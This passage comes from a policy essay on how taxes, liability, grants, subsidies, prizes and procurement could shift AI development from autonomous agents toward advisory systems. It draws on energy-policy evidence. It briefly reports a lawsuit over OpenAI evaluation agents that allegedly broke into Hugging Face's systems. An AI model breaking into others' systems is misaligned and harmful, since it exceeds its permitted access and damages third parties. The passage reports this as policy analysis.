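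A government could also make advisers cheaper by cutting taxes on employing people. If a quarter of the $40 hourly cost were tax, abolishing that tax would save $20 on the adviser's job and $5 on the agent's. At the original token price, the adviser would then be cheaper, and the government would not have to define an agent. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want to tax labour and software more equally to protect workers, and the same reform would favour advice over autonomy. But it would be expensive because it would apply to every job in the economy.

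A tax on long unattended runs comes closest to a carbon tax, since it would fall almost entirely on agents. But companies could avoid it by splitting up their runs, and it would be the same for careful and reckless agents, so it would give developers no reason to make agents safer. Whatever a government taxed, the tax could probably be lower if the government also subsidised the alternative, based on the energy models.

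### Aguirre's scale of liability

Liability avoids some of these problems because the developer pays for the harm itself. Suppose an agent saves its user $30 on each job compared with an adviser, but one job in 5,000 does $200,000 of damage to a stranger. The expected damage is $40 a job, so the adviser is better for society. If the developer always has to pay, it must raise its price to cover the risk, and customers will choose the adviser. If victims win compensation only half the time, the developer's expected cost is $20 a job and the agent is still cheaper for customers.

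Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes harsher liability rules for some AI designs than for others. Systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability would face strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the whole sum from any company responsible for the system. Aguirre argues that many companies contribute to an AI product, and that courts would struggle to work out whose mistake caused an accident. He compares the rule to the law on transporting explosives and radioactive waste.

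Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* add personal liability for executives and board members who are grossly negligent or deliberately break the rules, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. They also list safe harbours, which return a developer to ordinary liability, where the victim has to prove fault. A system qualifies if it is narrow, performs below expert level, is passive, uses little computing power, or is demonstrably safe and controllable. The developer would have to argue its case in writing to an agency or an accredited auditor, except for the computing test, which needs only credible estimates.

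The safe harbours would redirect research by letting a company escape the harshest rules if it changed its design, which would make qualifying designs more valuable to invent. But to count as "passive", a system must have very limited ability to act or to carry out complex tasks without direct human control, "even under modest modification". Most capable chatbots would probably fail this test, because it takes little code to turn a strong language model into an agent. A general predictor might fail for the same reason. If it did, its developer would have to prove that it was safe instead, and the rule would do little to favour a general adviser over a well-tested agent.

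The computing exemption has the opposite weakness. It covers any model trained and run below a computing threshold, which Aguirre would set at least ten times lower than his legal maximum. A fully autonomous general agent below the threshold would face only ordinary liability, and better algorithms would let more capable agents stay below it every year.

Liability also does little to deter a company when the possible damage exceeds its wealth. If a developer worth $10 billion has an agent with a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected payment is $10 million, or 1% of the expected harm. Personal and criminal penalties might make its executives more careful, but they cannot compensate the victims, and they come too late if the harm is permanent. Aguirre regards liability as a measure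 that governments can introduce quickly while they set up licensing, and accepts that it is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks.

Aguirre proposes limits on computing power for a different reason, mainly to prevent superintelligence. No model could use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in training or run faster than 10^20 operations a second. The training count would include any larger model that had helped to produce the training data, so a company couldn't avoid the limit by copying a big model into a small one. Aguirre also expects companies to respond by making smaller systems better and more specialised. That would favour narrow systems over general ones, but a small model can still act on its own.

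Progress in algorithms would make the caps less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing power needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at the same rate, after three years a developer could stay within the cap and get performance that would have required nearly 16 times as much computing power at the start. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate.

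### Agent liability in the courts

Existing law already makes companies pay for some of the harm their AI does, but it doesn't make them pay more if the AI is more autonomous. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 rules out a similar defense in civil cases. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

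The European Union is going further towards strict liability. Its 2024 directive on defective products covers software, including AI, and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. A victim will have to show that the product was defective but not that the developer was careless. Only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data, so a company could not claim under the directive if an agent broke into its computers. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases.

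The largest test so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Under Aguirre's rule, it would hardly matter whether anyone could have foreseen the attack, as long as the agents counted as highly autonomous, general and capable.

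The case also shows an advantage of liability over a tax on sales. The agents were taking part in OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluation, so a tax on tokens or runs sold to customers would not have applied to them. A successful lawsuit would make that kind of research more expensive. But OpenAI might not build fewer agents as a result, because a company accused of inadequate safeguards can improve them instead.

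### Safer agents and the rebound

The American government's labels, standards and fuel taxes for cars allowed manufacturers to respond by improving petrol engines rather than replacing them. AI developers are likely to respond to liability in a similar way, by making agents safer. Liability makes agents less attractive to sell, but it also makes preventing each accident more valuable, so developers have a reason to work on monitors, permission systems and better testing. A company that already sells agents will often find this easier than starting again with a system that only gives advice.

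*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how such safety work responds to policy. One provider sells a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider can pay for safety training, which helps every agency, or the agencies can train the model further for themselves. The agencies bear the cost of accidents, such as bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and bargain with the provider over the language model's price.

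Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider, on the other hand, may spend too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value that its safety work creates for its customers. When the agencies' own spending determines the outcome, the amount of safety training is

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where b is the cost of accidents, λ is the price of safety training, A measures how strongly an agency's profit depends on its costs, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases. With β at 0.5, fines that doubled b would raise safety training by 59% and reduce accidents per job by 21%.

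A subsidy that paid half the cost of safety training would have the same effect on safety, because only the ratio of b to λ matters. But fines make the AI less profitable to use and may slow its adoption, while subsidies make it more profitable. Fines are therefore better than subsidies for a government that wants safer agents and fewer of them. Audits that enforce a minimum level of safety also raise spending on safety, though a very strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market.

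Tsoy's model is also a reason to be wary of a token tax. The tax would act like an increase in the cost of running the AI, which in the model never increases safety training and usually reduces it, because businesses use the AI less and so gain less from making it safe.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. The model has only one kind of AI, so every improvement is a grey innovation and nobody can switch to a different design. It can help predict how liability would change agents, but not whether researchers would stop working on them.

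Safer technology can also encourage people to take more risk. Aghion and colleagues cite a finding that the fuel efficiency of American passenger cars rose by only 6.5% between 1980 and 2004, while their horsepower rose by 80%. Manufacturers had used most of the progress in engines to sell bigger and faster cars. In a 2012 draft, they added that people with efficient cars may drive more, and that there are physical limits to how efficient a petrol engine can be. Developers of agents could make a similar choice. With a better monitor, a company might do the same work with fewer accidents, or it might let its agents run for a week instead of a day.

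Whether total harm falls depends on how much use increases. Suppose an agent costs $40 to run and its developer adds $20 to cover liability, for a price of $60. A new monitor halves the accident rate, so the liability charge falls to $10 and the price to $50. If a 1% price cut raises use by about 3%, customers will run 73% more jobs and accidents will fall by 14%. If it raises use by about 5%, they will run two and a half times as many jobs and accidents will rise by 24%. Accidents stay the same if it raises use by about 3.8%. Even when accidents rise, the customers who run the extra jobs pay for the damage through the liability charge. If the government had subsidised the monitor without making anyone liable, strangers would bear the cost of those accidents.

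## Public grants and research subsidies

A research grant can help a new design before it has any customers. Suppose a medical predictor would cost a company 100 to develop and earn it 80. A grant of 30 turns a loss of 20 into a profit of 10, so the company goes ahead and the grant adds research. If the predictor would earn 120, the company would build it anyway, and the grant would only replace the company's own money. Economists call this crowding out. Officials who fund the most promising applications can easily fund projects that needed no help.

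Grants can also raise researchers' pay instead of increasing the amount of research. If a 1% rise in pay brings e% more people into a field, then about e/(1 + e) of any growth in the wage bill pays for extra researchers, and the rest raises everyone's pay. The share that pays for extra researchers is a third if e is 0.5 and three-quarters if e is 3. For science as a whole, e is probably low, because it takes years to train a scientist. It should be higher for a single branch of AI, since people can move in from neighbouring subjects. These moves reduce research in the subjects people leave, which is a drawback if a government wants more research in total, but helps if it wants fewer people working on agents and the people who move were doing that work.

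General tax relief for research does little to change its direction. A credit worth 5% of research costs would give $500 million to a company spending $10 billion on agents and $2.5 million to a laboratory spending $50 million on predictors.

### What small energy grants achieved

Some of the best evidence that grants can add research comes from the US Department of Energy's programme for small businesses. In 2013 a company could win up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to show that an idea was feasible. Winners could then apply for up to $1 million more. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used the department's confidential rankings of applicants to measure the grants' effect. Officials ranked the companies in each competition, about 11 on average, without knowing how many would win. A separate office then set the cutoff, usually after the first or second company. Companies just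 above and just below the cutoff were similar, so later differences between them should come from the grant.

The first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital, from 10% to 19% in an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014). Investors did not seem to treat the award as proof of quality. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), a report for the department, covered more than 4,500 applicants between 1995 and 2013 and added census records on jobs and pay.

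| Outcome | Effect of the $150,000 grant | Effect of the $1 million grant |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by later citations | About +250% | About +100% |
| Employees | +19% | No clear effect |
| Payroll | +29% | No clear effect |
| Revenue | +15% | No clear effect |
| Average wage | +11% | No clear effect |

Combined with the average patent counts in the report, these percentages imply that the small grant produced about ten times as much patenting per dollar as the large one. The true difference may be larger, because the estimate for the large grant is probably too high. Howell had too few applicants for the large grants to compare narrow winners with near-misses, so the study compared all the winners with all the losers.

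Roughly three-fifths of the growth in payroll came from extra staff and the rest from higher pay. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell explains that young companies short of cash often pay people less at first and more later. The grants helped them pay long-serving employees, so the higher pay was probably not a result of grants bidding up scientists' wages.

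She also explains why the larger grants did so little. Almost 40% of the first-stage winners never applied for more money, and companies with venture capital were especially likely to drop out. The rules excluded any company that had changed its business strategy or was majority-owned by investors, which kept out many of the most promising ones. Among larger companies that won many awards, the grants seem to have displaced private money.

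These results show that grants can make companies more inventive, but they don't show that the grants made energy research cleaner. The same programme ran competitions on solar-powered desalination and on getting more oil out of tar sands. Howell couldn't see whether the new patents came from the funded projects, and companies do move away from the work they were funded to do. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, gives the example of Subsurface Insights, which won a grant to monitor contaminated ground and later supplied companies that store heat in aquifers. A company with a grant to build a predictor might similarly discover that its best customers build agents. To stop the company from shifting its work towards agents, a government would need something like the rule against changing strategy, which might drive away the best applicants.

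Narrow instructions can also weaken a grant. Howell and three co-authors compared two kinds of US Air Force competition for small companies. In the conventional kind, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. Winning had no measurable effect on whether the military adopted the technology, whether the company raised venture capital or how much it patented. In the open kind, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need, and winning increased all three. Open competitions did better partly because they attracted newer companies, but they also worked better for companies that entered both kinds. An AI programme could probably keep much of this benefit by prohibiting unsupervised action and leaving the rest of the design to applicants.

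### What energy research displaced

Extra research at a company may displace other research there or elsewhere. Popp and Newell (2009), in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, looked for such losses across American industry. They found that when companies spent more on energy research, industries that did little of it did not cut their own research. But among 31 companies working on alternative energy, each additional energy patent was associated with about one fewer patent of other kinds within the same company. This estimate was similar in most versions of the analysis but statistically significant in only some. Thirteen companies in the car industry showed no clear loss, although the sample was too small to rule one out.

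The lost patents were often of a kind that climate policy is meant to discourage. At 12 oil refiners, refining tended to make up a smaller share of patents in years when alternative energy made up a larger share (correlation −0.70). Drilling patents showed a similar pattern between 1973 and 1987. Some of this relationship is automatic, because shares must add up to 100%. Still, Popp and Newell point out that a company may be moving its researchers to more profitable work, and that a government may want this shift.

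Later inventors cited the alternative-energy patents more often than the companies' other patents, but apparently no more often than the refining and drilling patents they most likely replaced. The shift therefore did not obviously produce more useful knowledge, and its benefit to society would have to come from cleaner energy. A programme that moved researchers from agents to predictors might likewise not increase the total amount of useful AI research.

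About two-thirds of the refiners' "alternative" patents were for turning coal into gas or liquid fuel, which replaced oil without eliminating carbon emissions. Similarly, a funder that accepted companies' own descriptions of "less agentic" AI could end up supporting research that doesn't make AI less agentic. Popp and Newell studied increases in energy research regardless of their cause, including high oil prices, so their estimates may not apply to grants.

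Public money can also attract private research. Myers describes a study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues that examined grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. It found that the grants increased companies' own research spending, and that extra patents in one area did not reduce patenting in others.

### The price of changing topic

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Harvard economist Kyle Myers measured how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. Scientists can ask the NIH to fund almost any medical project, or they can answer a call for research on a particular subject. Myers used the text of scientists' earlier publications to measure how close each call was to their own work. He then compared how closeness and money affected their decisions to apply, and calculated how much money it would take to move them to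 a less familiar topic. The calculation also accounts for competition, because scientists know that a generous call will attract more rivals.

A scientist needs about four times as much expected funding to change direction by one standard deviation. The abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the difference at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. The virologist's likely next projects range from a monkey trial of a vaccine against another virus to a new method of tracking viruses' genetic changes, and that whole range covers only two standard deviations.

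Most scientists ignore funding calls far from their own work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work is closest to a call affects the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

If an AI programme quadrupled researchers' grants by adding $1 million a year to each, a grant would rise from about $333,000 to about $1.33 million a year, and 300 of these grants would cost $400 million a year. But scientists already working on the subject are the most likely to apply. If they won 100 of the 300 grants, the government would be paying $2 million a year for each of the 200 researchers who switched to it.

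Moving researchers further costs more, but it is hard to say how much. If each additional standard deviation added another $1 million to each grant, moving all 300 researchers by two standard deviations would cost $700 million a year. If each one quadrupled the grant again, it would cost $1.6 billion a year. Myers did not test changes this large.

AI researchers may be cheaper to move to a new research topic than biologists. Biologists may need new laboratory equipment, and a single piece often costs more than $100,000, while a programmer who trains agents could train a predictor with much of the same code and the same chips. But an AI researcher may give up a company salary far above any in university medicine, and a grant would have to make up at least some of the difference.

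The price looks more reasonable over a career, because scientists who won the targeted grants tended to stay with their new topics. If a five-year grant changed fifteen years of someone's work, the extra $5 million would come to about $333,000 a year. Myers also found that the targeted calls produced at least as many publications as ordinary grants and attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

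How an agency recruits applicants also matters. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, compared scientists who had won energy grants with similar scientists who had not. After the award, the winners' publications moved closer to the subject of the grant. The shift was largest at ARPA-E, an American agency for high-risk energy research that deliberately recruits people from outside the field, and smaller for general calls from the National Science Foundation. These results are compatible with Myers's finding that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topics, because Popp and colleagues measured the shift only among scientists whom a grant had already attracted.

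ARPA-E's record since 2009 is encouraging, though the headline figures overstate its effect. The National Academies' *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (2026) announced an evaluation that recommended reliable funding for the agency. Grist, an environmental news site, reported that ARPA-E had invested $4 billion and that its projects had attracted more than $20 billion in further funding and produced more than 1,400 patents. Other companies tried to replicate the technology after about 40% of the grants. Funded projects did much better than rejected ones, but ARPA-E chose the projects it thought best, so some of them would have done well anyway.

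A separate study compared the start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with similar companies. The funded start-ups patented at twice the rate, UMass Amherst reported, but they were no more successful as businesses than other clean-energy start-ups.

### Public and private budgets

Acemoglu and colleagues say the US federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which they call "surely enough money to move the needle". They would spend part of it on collaboration between people and AI, because some combinations of people and AI make worse decisions than either would alone.

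Private research budgets are much larger. OpenAI told its shareholders that it had spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, more than four times the rate of federal spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned at the start of 2026 to invest about $650 billion that year, mainly in data centres and chips. That total is not comparable with the federal $3 billion, because it includes buildings, power equipment and chips that are used mostly to serve customers rather than for research.

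In the energy model's worked example, clean technology started half as productive as dirty technology, and the government had to pay 62% of clean research costs. On the same terms, $10 billion a year of research on less agentic systems would cost the public $6.2 billion, about twice the $3 billion federal AI research budget. The programme for 300 researchers would take 13% of that budget. Federal grants could therefore create a new field, but could not fund it for long if its designs needed as much computing power as the leading agents.

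### Money for predictors, proofs and agents

Public support for LawZero is smaller than the programme for 300 researchers. If Canada and Germany paid their full C$300 million over five years, LawZero would receive C$60 million a year, or about US$43 million at 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar. That would support 32 researchers at US$1.33 million each per year. The money also has to pay for computing, which leaves less for people.

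Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has taken a different approach with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Researchers would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and state what must never happen there. An AI system would then have to prove that its plan kept to those limits, and a simpler program would check the proof. The guarantee would not cover any fault that the model left out.

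ARIA originally planned to give about £18 million to a single organisation to develop the AI for this work. It dropped that plan in late 2025, as general-purpose models improved faster than it had expected, and put more effort into tools for writing and checking mathematical models. This was a sensible use of a small budget, since ARIA no longer had to compete with companies that could spend far more on training. But the programme now relies more on general-purpose models built by others. Its tools could also make agents safer and easier to sell, much as LawZero's guardrail might.

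Governments are also funding agents. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, partly to develop agents for military work. The combined ceiling of $800 million is more than three times the most LawZero could receive from Canada and Germany. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to build a platform where AI agents can test hypotheses and automate research. Neither department set out to favour one AI design over another, but their funding for agents offsets some of the effect of grants for the alternatives.

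### Where smaller sums could matter

A modest grant is most likely to make a difference in a subject that companies have little reason to study. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful. Only two were about "safety by design", meaning new kinds of AI that are built to be safe, for example because researchers can prove how they will behave. Delaney and colleagues thought such work might progress slowly without outside funding.

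The count is now old and leaves out any work the companies did not publish. Companies may also have avoided the subject because they thought it would fail, so their neglect doesn't show that it is promising. But the field is so small that even 20 new researchers could make a large difference. They could also find out at fairly low cost whether a design deserves more money, much as the small energy grants paid for tests of whether an idea was feasible.

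Students are cheaper to redirect than established scientists because they have less earlier work to give up. If a doctoral student cost $100,000 a year, the $400 million for 300 established researchers would support 4,000 students. Many would later leave for companies. Acemoglu and colleagues report that industry hired nearly 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. At that rate, about 1,200 of the 4,000 would work outside industry. Those who joined companies might stay interested in less agentic designs, but their employers would decide whether they could work on them.

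Grants of computing time avoid the problem of rising salaries, at least directly. At $2.50 per chip per hour, running a thousand AI chips for a year would cost about $22 million. That wouldn't pay to train a model that rivals the leading agents, but university groups could use the chips to test whether a predictor's probabilities were trustworthy, or whether it developed goals as it grew. Since January 2024 the US National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme, has given academics access to computing power. A funder could reserve part of such a resource for less agentic designs and require researchers to publish the results. But success at that scale wouldn't prove that a design still worked in a much larger model, and someone would eventually have to pay to test it at that size.

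All of these uses need lasting funding. The EFI Foundation, an energy research organisation, counted 345 awards that the US Department of Energy cancelled in 2025, worth $11.08 billion in total. If researchers gave up other work to take a grant, cancelling it means losing that work as well as the unfinished project.

Cutting public funding can also change who controls the research. Howell and four co-authors studied researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding had fallen. The researchers' chance of founding a high-tech company fell by nearly half, while their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled. They also published less, especially basic research. This was partly because private funders replaced the government and claimed rights over the results. If a government dropped a programme on less agentic AI after a few years, companies that build agents would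 be among the most likely to hire its researchers or fund their work.

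## Procurement, deployment subsidies, prizes and purchase commitments

A government that commits to buying a product can make its development profitable without choosing the research team or method. Suppose a medical predictor costs $30 million to develop and earns $10 for each patient it assesses. The company needs three million patients to break even, so if hospitals would use the predictor for only two million, it won't start the project. If the government promises to pay for another two million, the project becomes profitable.

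A larger market also makes later improvements worth more. A way to save $1 per patient is worth $2 million to a company with two million patients and $4 million to one with four million. Economists call this effect on research "demand pull". Companies may also find cheaper ways to make a product by making a lot of it, which economists call "learning by doing". A subsidy for early buyers can therefore lower the price for later buyers. Solar power is the best-studied case.

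### German tariffs and the price of solar panels

From 1991, German law required grid operators to buy renewable electricity at a modest minimum price. A law passed in 2000 guaranteed much higher prices, called feed-in tariffs, for 20 years after installation. Electricity users covered the extra cost through a surcharge on their bills. *The Impacts of Feed-in Tariffs on Innovation* (Böhringer, Cuntz and colleagues, 2014) reports that the yearly subsidy rose from less than €1 billion in 2000 to about €20 billion in 2013. Over roughly the same period, the renewable share of German electricity rose from 7% to 23%.

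The effect on German inventors is less clear. In the 2014 paper, Böhringer and colleagues found no clear effect of the new tariffs on solar patents, though they had only 45 observations across five technologies. Their later version, *The impact of the German feed-in tariff scheme on innovation* (2017), found that tariffs had encouraged renewable-energy patents over the two decades. But the expensive tariffs after 2000 had no clearly greater effect than the modest ones before.

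The 2014 count covered only patents first filed in Germany, whereas most solar panels came from abroad. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden 2022) studied the manufacturers and measured innovation by the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity. A more efficient panel needs less material for the same power, so it is cheaper to make. Gerarden used the sales and panel efficiency of 15 large manufacturers between 2010 and 2015 to estimate their gain from each improvement and its cost, which was about $109 million. Gerarden then simulated the same years without subsidies for buyers.

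Without the subsidies, panel sales would have been 51% lower if manufacturers had innovated just as much, and 78% lower after accounting for the lost innovation. The larger figure assumes that subsidies reduced all manufacturing costs in the same proportion as the costs that depend on efficiency, which Gerarden calls "somewhat speculative". Efficiency accounted for between 3% and 32% of the fall in costs. When Gerarden counted only that part, innovation added about 4% to the economic benefits of the subsidies, whereas in the preferred estimate it more than doubled them. Demand probably did make panel makers innovate more, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

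Most of the benefit went to other countries. German subsidies stimulated innovation that led people to buy more solar panels, and 86% of those extra panels were installed outside Germany. In 2025 Germany had record solar expansion but little or no large-scale panel manufacturing, according to IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar research programme.

Germany is still paying renewable energy subsidies that it promised for 20 years. By June 2025 the federal government had spent €7.3 billion that year on support for renewables, most of it on solar, especially old rooftop tariffs (S&P Global, 2025). Homeowners were willing to pay only 67 cents for each euro of future benefit, according to *Solar Installations in Private Homes* (2025), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW. Von Ditfurth and Rausch conclude in *How cost-effective were subsidies for solar energy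 in Germany?* that the tariffs used public money inefficiently. AI investors might discount a long promise even more heavily, since they can't know what kind of AI anyone will want in ten years.

### Subsidies for makers and buyers in China

China's solar industry started by exporting, with help from local governments. According to IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*, Beijing created a large home market only after European governments cut their subsidies in the financial crisis. Cities chose different subsidies at different times, so in *Ray of Hope?* Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) could compare them. They read every Chinese solar regulation they could find and identified 78 city subsidies. They matched each subsidizing city with a weighted mix of cities that never adopted a subsidy but whose solar industries had been developing in the same way.

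Patents by solar firms rose by about 64% in cities that adopted any subsidy, and the effect lasted at least 13 years. The effect depended heavily on the type of subsidy.

| What the city subsidised | Cities by 2020 | Change in solar firms' patents |
|---|---|---|
| Installing panels | 30 | No clear effect |
| Making panels | 19, including the 10 below | About +140% |
| Making panels and research together | 10 | About +190% |

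Chinese patents are easy to obtain, but the results were similar when Banares-Sanchez and colleagues gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited. The weak result for installation subsidies is only limited evidence against demand pull, because a household in one city can spend its subsidy on panels made in another. A comparison between cities therefore misses much of the effect on manufacturers.

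To allow for that, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a model of the whole country in which cities trade with and learn from each other. In the model, the subsidies explain about half of the fall in solar prices between 2004 and 2020, and each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, or about twice that including climate benefits. All three kinds of subsidy were worthwhile, but research subsidies brought the most benefit per dollar. That ranking depends on the model, because no city subsidised research alone. In a shorter account for general readers, also called *Ray of Hope?* (2026), they warn that the success may not carry over to mature industries, where there is less left to learn, and that China may have displaced solar manufacturers in other countries.

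### Learning, scale and invention

Experience, bigger factories and new inventions can all make a product cheaper as sales grow, so a chart of price against sales can't show how much each contributed. Engineering data give a rough breakdown for solar panels, whose cost per watt fell from about $29 in 1980 to about $1 in 2012. Research and development accounted for roughly 59% of the fall, larger scale for 22% and learning on the production line for 7%. Scale became more important after 2001, as a typical factory's output grew from 13 megawatts of panels a year to 1,000. On one standard assumption, labour, power and equipment cost 46% less per panel in a factory ten times as large.

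Learning can matter more in services. Bradt found that when a California solar panel installer's accumulated output rose by 1%, its installation-specific costs fell by 0.7%, and competitors learned from its experience too. The state's subsidy for buyers still raised solar adoption by only 4%.

Savings from producing AI advisers at scale would come mainly from chips and data centres, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Agents use the same hardware, so a programme that helped pay for it would make agents cheaper too. Developers would also learn from records of use, such as when a doctor rejected a suggestion and what turned out to be wrong with the patient. They could use those records to improve the adviser, but also to train an agent to make the decision itself.

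Demand also influences which inventions companies attempt. For *The Two Faces of Market Support* (2013), Hoppmann, Peters and colleagues interviewed 24 managers at nine solar manufacturers and 16 industry experts. Growing sales gave the companies more money for research, so their total spending on new technologies rose. But companies with mature designs moved a larger share of their spending into factories and small improvements to meet demand. Companies with newer designs had little to sell and fell further behind on cost. Hoppmann and colleagues concluded that strong support for buyers can lock an industry into its established designs.

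If a government subsidised AI advice for hospitals this year, most of the money would probably go to companies that sell both chatbots and agents. LawZero has no product yet. Policies that increase demand could enlarge the market for advice without helping Scientist AI or another new design, unless the buyer asked for something existing chatbots can't do.

### Prizes and promises to buy

Solar subsidies paid for any ordinary panel, whereas the sponsor of a prize or an advance purchase commitment can ask for something that nobody sells yet.

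| Scheme | Money offered | What the product had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US super-efficient refrigerator contest, 1992 | About $30 million from 24 electricity companies | Use at least 25% less electricity than the 1993 federal limit, with no ozone-depleting chemicals | Whirlpool won, but sold too few to collect the full sum |
| L Prize for lighting, 2008 | $10 million from the US government | Replace a 60-watt bulb using less than 10 watts, and last 25,000 hours | Philips won in 2011 |
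| Pneumococcal vaccine commitment, 2009 | $1.5 billion from five governments and the Gates Foundation | Protect children in poor countries, at no more than $3.50 a dose in the long run | More than 150 million children vaccinated |
| Frontier carbon-removal fund, 2022 | $925 million at first, from Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey | Store carbon for over 1,000 years, with a path to less than $100 a tonne | Large contracts, but few tonnes delivered so far |

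The refrigerator contest's sponsors paid Whirlpool for each refrigerator it sold in their areas, which protected them from spending the whole prize on a product that customers were slow to buy. From 2001, after the contest had ended, federal rules required all new refrigerators to use about 30% less electricity than the 1993 limit, a level that Whirlpool had already shown was possible.

The L Prize had requirements for almost everything except price. Philips supplied 2,000 bulbs, and the government tested samples for 18 months, but the rules only suggested a first-year price of $22. The winning bulb went on sale in 2012 for as much as $60. A year later, the American company Cree was selling a slightly dimmer bulb with less accurate colours for about $13. The prize showed that an excellent bulb could be made, but most customers wanted a good bulb they could afford.

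The pneumococcal vaccine commitment did fix a price. Pneumococcal bacteria cause pneumonia and meningitis, and most of the children they kill live in poor countries. Participating manufacturers had to supply their vaccines for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. The fund paid them another $3.50 for each early dose, and had enough money to do this for about 430 million doses. The World Bank backed the donors' pledges, so manufacturers didn't have to rely on several governments to keep paying.

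In poor countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine, which had an advance purchase commitment, caught up with the world average almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, which had none, according to the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two vaccines differed in other ways. The commitment did less for invention than its size implies, because GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished their vaccines by 2009. The money mainly persuaded them to build enough capacity for poor countries. A cheaper Indian vaccine, at $2 a dose, qualified only at the end of 2019, when the two companies had already secured most of the fund.

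Frontier supports much less mature technology. It pays some start-ups in advance for small amounts of carbon removal and promises others larger sums on delivery. In its first large contract, in 2023, it agreed to pay Charm Industrial $53 million to remove 112,000 tonnes by 2030. That is about $473 a tonne, nearly five times the long-term goal. Frontier deliberately pays this much so that companies can learn. Measurement is a harder problem. A company that injects oil made from plant waste underground can weigh the oil, but one that spreads crushed rock on fields has to estimate how much carbon the rock absorbs.

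These schemes did best where a laboratory could check the product and companies believed the sponsor would pay. A prize for "less agentic AI" would fail the first condition because it is hard to tell an agent from an adviser. A sponsor would have to choose a particular task, such as a nurse recognising sepsis, and test how well people did it with the software.

### Chinese police contracts and facial recognition

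The closest evidence on government purchases of AI concerns purchases by Chinese police forces. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition software companies and matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. A company that works for the police may train its software on street-camera video, which no private customer could supply in the same quantities.

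Some police forces had far more cameras than others, so Beraja and colleagues called a contract data-rich if the area had more new cameras per person than the median. They then compared companies before and after their first police contract, and compared those with data-rich contracts to the rest. Both groups gained money, reputation and political contacts from police work, so the main difference between them was the amount of video.

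Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts produced about two more new commercial products than companies with other contracts. A commercial product might, for example, track shoppers through a store. The companies with data-rich contracts also produced more government software, so the police work did not simply take engineers away from other customers. The two groups had followed similar paths before the contracts. Beraja and colleagues also checked whether access to capital, different tasks or local connections could explain the result, and concluded that they could not. The software that sorted products by customer was right only 72% of the time, so the exact count is uncertain.

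The comparison shows that a government can affect what AI companies build for everyone else, even without intending to. But it measures the value of the data more than that of the sale, and it doesn't show companies moving from one AI design to another. Part of the burden fell on people whose faces the police had recorded and who had no say in it.

A health service could use the same mechanism by giving companies supervised access to patient records if they built tools for doctors. Records of symptoms, decisions and outcomes would be very useful for a predictor. But Beraja and colleagues attribute the commercial products to companies' ability to reuse data, or models trained on it, for other purposes. A company could likewise reuse medical records to build an agent. To prevent this, the health service would have to keep the data on its own computers and control what happened to any model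 trained there.

### Public money in hospitals and schools

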